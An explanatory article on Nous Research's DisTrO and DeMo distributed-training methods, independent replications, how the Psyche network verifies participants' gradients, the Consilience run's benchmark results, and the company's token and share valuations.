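In a test with two machines and a 1-billion-parameter language model, FlexDeMo ran about 2.6 times faster than ordinary training with AdamW, and its best settings reached a lower training loss. An outside group has therefore confirmed the basic idea that processors can leave most of the momentum unsent and still train a good model. But the compression was much milder than in the company's boldest claims. The group's best language-model result used a setting of 1/32.

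With 64 machines, DeMo's loss was almost as good as AdamW's, but training took significantly longer. From and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the operation that collects every machine's message, which also makes downloads grow with the number of participants. Their cluster had a fast network, on which ordinary training works well, so DeMo might still be faster over slow links. But the slowdown appeared at 64 machines, far fewer than the thousands some readers had imagined.

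The group also tried choosing the values to send at random. Processors that share a random seed make the same choices, so they don't need to send the values' positions and can fit twice as many values into the same bandwidth. Random selection did better than DeMo at translation but worse at image classification and language modelling. On the 64 machines, it was about 64% faster than ordinary training, with a somewhat worse loss than DeMo. Picking the largest patterns, as DeMo does, therefore helps with language models, but random selection is much simpler, gives a good part of the benefit and scales better to many machines.

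From and colleagues also measured training at speeds like those of a home connection, which the DisTrO team had only calculated. When the link between two machines was limited to 10 megabits a second, random selection was about 18 times faster than sending everything and 3.3 times faster than DeMo. DeMo was therefore roughly five times faster than sending everything, a useful gain but far smaller than the headline reductions in data sent. The models were small, and the two machines were on a controlled local network without the dropouts of the real internet.

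In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues (2025), a group in Berlin, combined DeMo's compression with DiLoCo's infrequent synchronisation. They reported up to 16 times less communication than DiLoCo alone, with slightly less accurate predictions. For a small language model, total traffic fell from 94 GB to 6.7 GB with two workers, a 14-fold saving, but from 141 GB to 16.8 GB with four, an 8-fold saving. The advantage again shrank as workers joined, though two group sizes are limited evidence.

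### The missing DisTrO paper

In its August 2024 report, Nous promised a detailed paper, the complete method and the code. In December 2024 the project page still listed "DisTrO Paper and Code" as coming soon. SourcePulse's *DisTrO by NousResearch*, a later summary of the page, links only to the preliminary report and to DeMo's paper and code. No full DisTrO paper appears to have come out since. Some coverage treated the promise as fulfilled. VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model*, for example, called DisTrO "open-source" while the company was still promising the code.

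Nous Research has disclosed parts of the method in other ways. It previewed Psyche's training code and promised to open the rest. Its *Democratizing AI* explains how Psyche uses DisTrO. Like DeMo, the system applies the cosine transform, but it can send only each coefficient's sign and position, which makes the messages more than three times smaller again. If that saving multiplies with DeMo's, the k = 2 setting would send about 1,000 times less data than AdamW, the low end of the range the company gave for pre-training in 2024. The published DeMo results do not show whether a model trained with both savings would be as good.

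DisTrO is a family of methods, so DeMo's results don't settle every question about it. The first experiment used DisTrO-AdamW, whose workings remain unpublished, so nobody outside the company can repeat the 857-fold result exactly. No published experiment supports the 10,000-fold figure for fine-tuning or the statement that DisTrO is "remarkably resilient" when a few participants drop out or return faulty results. The report's case for a permissionless network depends partly on that resilience.

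The guess that larger models would tolerate more compression also remains open. The DeMo results are slight evidence against it. With k = 1, the 300-million-parameter model matched its AdamW baseline, while the 1-billion-parameter model fell a little short. Results from two small models aren't enough to settle the question, and Nous Research has since used DisTrO in much larger runs, of 15 billion and 40 billion parameters.

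## The token valuation and the network behind it

In April 2025, crypto investors reportedly valued Nous Research's planned tokens at $1 billion, when the company had issued none and was still building its network. Whether the valuation was hype depends on what the investors bought and what the network has done since.

### What a token valuation measures

A company's share valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. A token valuation uses the same multiplication, but the tokens may not exist yet:

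token valuation = price per token × planned total supply

Suppose a project plans to issue 1 billion tokens and an investor pays $50 million for the right to 50 million of them. At $1 per token, the token valuation is $1 billion, and the investor has bought 5% of the planned supply. Nobody has paid for the other 95% or knows what the public would pay for it.

Investors often buy shares and receive a right to future tokens in the same deal. The terms of the Nous Research deal are private, so the 5% is only an illustration.

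Tokens need not carry a claim on profits, so they can gain or lose value for different reasons than shares do. A token that people need in order to use a network is worth more when more people use the network. If Nous Research made good profits from other products while no one used Psyche, the company's shares could be valuable and its tokens nearly worthless.

### The funding rounds

CypherHunter's *on Jan 10, 2024, Nous Research raised $5.2 million* records an early seed round led by Distributed Global and OSS Capital. Schwartz put the company's total seed funding at about $20 million. Paradigm, one of the largest crypto venture firms, provided almost all of the $50 million round that followed in April 2025. Paradigm confirmed the amount, but the $1 billion valuation came from a single anonymous source. The investors had priced a token when Nous Research had not decided whether to issue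 one.

In July 2026 The Block reported, citing TechCrunch, that Nous Research was close to raising at least $75 million at a $1.5 billion valuation. Robot Ventures, a firm known for crypto investments, was leading the round. It closed in October at $90 million. Dina attributed the $1.5 billion figure to The Wall Street Journal and noted that Nous Research gave no valuation.

Neither report specifies whether the $1.5 billion refers to shares or tokens. It probably refers to shares, since The Wall Street Journal's figure is for the company and the new investors include technology companies such as Nvidia. If so, The Block was comparing a share valuation with a token valuation when it called the new figure a "sharp step up" from $1 billion. The Block also described the token as "yet-to-launch", and there is no sign that Nous Research has launched one since.

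No named critic appears to have made a detailed case that the 2025 price was too high, and Schwartz quoted nobody who thought so. But Paradigm had reasons to pay a high price that had little to do with Psyche. Crypto companies had struggled to break into AI. Paradigm had signalled a move towards AI after FTX, a crypto exchange it had invested in, collapsed in 2022, and some of its backers had questioned the move. Nous Research became its largest AI investment. An unissued token also has no public market where doubters could sell and push the price down.

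Paradigm partner Arjun Balaji defended the investment by contrasting the company's "open, community-oriented approach" with closed labs. The sum was modest for Paradigm, about 6% of the $850 million fund it had raised the year before. Venture firms expect many of their investments to fail, so the price may have reflected a small chance of a very large success.

### Malhotra's case for a blockchain

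Despite crypto's reputation for grift, Malhotra told Schwartz that a blockchain was "really the only way" to make such a large and democratic training run possible. He argued that it could pay people for the use of their idle computers and keep out bad actors.

Malhotra was probably right that payment attracts more hardware than goodwill does, but he overstated the case, because volunteers have also supplied computing power on a huge scale. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had more computing power at its peak than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined. But Bitcoin, which pays the people who run its machines, has attracted about $30 billion of equipment. Epoch AI estimates that this much money could pay for a training run more than 100 times larger than one on Folding@home's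 peak capacity.

The argument about bad actors relies on Byzantine fault tolerance, the property that lets a network's honest members agree on one record even when other members fail or lie. Such systems can typically tolerate bad members that make up less than a third of the network. But agreement on the record doesn't prove that a gradient was computed from the right text, so Psyche needs other checks to protect the model.

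### How Psyche checks its participants

Nous Research describes a system in which participants, called clients, check one another:

1. A program on Solana, the coordinator, keeps the list of clients and supplies a random number. This number determines which text each client trains on and which clients act as witnesses.
2. Each client trains on its text and sends a compressed result to the others.
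3. The witnesses record which results have arrived and send the coordinator a summary. If too few witnesses report, the training stops and the clients regroup.
4. Some clients repeat other clients' work and compare the results.

The random assignment makes cheating harder because clients can't choose their own text or witnesses. But the witnesses' summaries mainly show that results arrived, so a worthless result that arrives on time passes this check. Each summary is a Bloom filter, a compact record that never misses an item added to it but occasionally appears to include one that wasn't.

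Psyche checks whether a result is honest only by comparing it with repeated work, and the comparison is difficult. Two identical processors can produce slightly different numbers from the same text, because rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations. What a client sends under DisTrO also depends partly on the client's internal state. Honest results therefore rarely match exactly, so Psyche has to check whether they are similar enough.

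It compares results using three measures. The Jaccard index divides the number of entries two results share by the number of distinct entries in both. If two results have ten entries each and share eight, the index is 8/12, or about 0.67. Manhattan distance adds up the differences between values, and Hamming distance counts the positions where the results differ. Nous Research uses all three because an attacker could game any one of them.

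The company still has to decide how much difference to allow. If the limit is too strict, Psyche will reject honest work, and if it is too loose, an attacker can push the model slightly in the same direction at every step. Nous Research acknowledged the problem when it introduced the system, writing that "a practical implementation is still an open problem". It does not appear to have announced a solution since.

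Psyche's compression offers some protection against attackers. In the mode that sends only the sign of each coefficient, every value has the same size, so no client can overwhelm the others by sending enormous numbers. Several attackers working together could still steer the model.

A rival project has used a more direct check. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet with participants who needed no approval. A validator tested a sample of the submissions by measuring how well the model predicted text before and after applying each one. It also compared the improvement on a participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. A participant whose submission helped more on the other text had probably not done the assigned work, and received a negative score.

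Covenant also runs on a blockchain, Bittensor, but the blockchain does not evaluate the gradients either. The validator evaluates them, so participants have to trust it. Its tests might also miss a backdoor that leaves the model's ordinary predictions intact. Still, Covenant completed an open run with a working check, which Psyche does not appear to have done.

### Who has trained on Psyche

Although LambdaClass promised a network open to anyone, the known runs have so far used data centres or approved participants.

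The first public test, the 15-billion-parameter run in 2024, used machines from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster. Nous Research reported that it added machines partway through and that individual failures had "zero impact", though its announcement gives no measurements. The run showed that separate data centres could train one model together without special cabling between them. That is useful, but the machines came from companies that already rent out computing power.

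Nous Research planned to open its screened test network to everyone "over time", and expected gaming cards such as Nvidia's 4090 to take part. But its first large model, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, was too big for those cards, since its weights alone need 80 GB and a 4090 has 24 GB of memory. The company wrote that the model was small enough to train on a single server with eight H100 data-centre processors.

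Covenant was "permissionless" in that anyone could join without approval, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which very few people have at home.

Psyche has since trained smaller models. In autumn 2025 the Psyche Foundation, which publishes models from the network, listed a series of 4-billion-parameter models. Their names match the company's plan to compare different mixtures of training text.

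Hermes 4.3 is the best evidence that the network can do useful work. Nous Research fine-tuned it across 24 Psyche nodes in data centres, and this version did better on the company's set of tests than a conventionally trained copy. The nodes exchanged data while they computed, so communication caused no delay. The result suggests that the network can fine-tune a commercial model without an obvious loss of quality, but it doesn't show that Psyche trains better models, because the two versions used different optimizers and the company reported only one run of each.

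### The Consilience run

Nous Research planned to train Consilience from scratch on 20 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues list the version they tested as trained on 1.2 trillion, or 6% of the plan. The total may have been higher. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs over the internet, including Consilience, used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations. The upper figure would mean about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 12% of the plan, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

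The next table gives some results from Lidin and colleagues. INTELLECT-1 is an earlier model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet, while Meta trained Llama 2 in its own data centres. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25%, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

| | Consilience | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
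| Parameters | 40B | 10B | 72B | 7B |
| Tokens | 1.2T | 1T | 1.1T | 2T |
| MMLU | 24.2 | 32.7 | 67.1 | 41.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 31.1 | 44.8 | 56.8 | 45.1 |
| HellaSwag | 63.7 | 70.3 | 80.6 | 76.2 |

Consilience did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven of the paper's tests, despite using at least four times as much computation. Its MMLU score was no better than guessing.

The comparison comes from a competitor and is unfair to Consilience in one respect. Consilience's training stopped long before the planned end of the run, when developers usually lower the learning rate, which often improves a model considerably. Nous Research had also chosen broad training text over text that would raise test scores. The results therefore don't settle whether DisTrO can produce a good 40-billion-parameter model.

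Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* explains the end of the run as a move "from provability to performance". The company thought Consilience had proved that large-scale training over the internet worked, and that it was time to make better models. The post doesn't mention how much of the planned training text the model had seen.

The slow pace may also have contributed. Psyche Foundation's first trained checkpoint of the 40B model dates from mid-May 2025 and the last from mid-August. If the network processed 1.2 to 2.5 trillion tokens in those three months, the full 20 trillion would have taken two to just over four years at that rate, and the model would have been badly out of date by the time it was finished.

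In the same post, Nous Research claimed that Consilience was "the largest distributed pre-training run ever", by both parameters and data. That appears to be correct among the known runs over the internet at the time, but the lead over INTELLECT-1 in data was only about 20% on the lower token count, far less than the original plan implied. The claim is wrong if it isn't limited to runs over the internet, because large developers routinely distribute training across thousands of processors. Llama 2 70B, for example, had more parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens.

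Covenant-72B has since overtaken Consilience in parameter count. Lidin and colleagues also claim that theirs is the largest run by computation, which is true if Consilience was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens but not if it was trained on 2.5 trillion. They argue that earlier runs with approved participants "do not yet realize the full promise of democratized participation". As competitors, they have an interest in saying so, but the description fits Consilience.

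Covenant's success also supports part of the company's technical case. Like DeMo, its training method sends only the largest values from small blocks and saves the rest for later, but it also lets each participant train alone for 30 steps between exchanges, which DeMo does not.

### The gap to the largest models

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier models such as Grok 4. The computation used in internet training had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

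Epoch AI considers this unlikely within the decade. It expects bandwidth-saving methods to keep improving, but doubts that independent projects can gather enough processors. Based on Folding@home and Bitcoin, it estimates that today's networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold.

Psyche would have further to go than Covenant's network, the leading one, to match a frontier data centre. Epoch AI put Covenant's network at about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, roughly 300 times less than a frontier data centre. The Hermes 4.3 run processed 144,000 tokens a second, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, a thirtieth of Covenant's speed. Nous Research may not have used all the computers available to it, but nothing it has published suggests a network near the frontier.

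Many proposals for regulating AI assume that developers of the most powerful models need enormous data centres, which inspectors can find and monitor. If internet training caught up with the frontier, developers could use thousands of scattered machines instead, which would be much harder to track. Epoch AI therefore argues that internet training limits which models such rules can reach, even if it stays behind.

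Nous Research presents the same property as an advantage, calling Psyche "censorship-resistant". The concern is mostly about the future, because a government that wanted to stop a run like Consilience could still go to the company that approved the participants, or to the data centres.

### What the 2026 valuation rests on

The latest investors seem to have invested mainly because of Hermes Agent. The July talks came five months after its release, and The Block linked them to developers' growing interest in it. The money will fund the agent's business edition, which, according to Dina, will let companies choose their models and keep their use of AI private.

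Nous Research has also published little about Psyche on its blog since Hermes 4.3. Later posts cover the agent, faster attention methods and expert parallelism, which splits a model across processors and normally needs very fast links between them. Psyche may still matter to investors as a long-term option, especially those with rights to a future token, but there is little sign that it drove the new price.

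Subscriptions could support a valuation more directly than an unissued token can, but Nous Research has not published its subscription revenue. As a rough guide, a $1.5 billion valuation at 20 times yearly revenue would require $75 million a year. At $20 a month, that would take about 310,000 subscribers, or fewer if many chose the more expensive plans. The company must also pay for its subscribers' use of other developers' models, so it keeps only part of the subscription revenue.

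Investors have been paying high prices for AI agent companies generally. Dina notes that Instinct, which makes an agent that phones restaurants, raised $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation. The $1.5 billion figure could therefore still reflect hype, though more about agents than crypto. Hermes Agent at least has many users and a way to charge them, which Psyche did not have when Paradigm invested.
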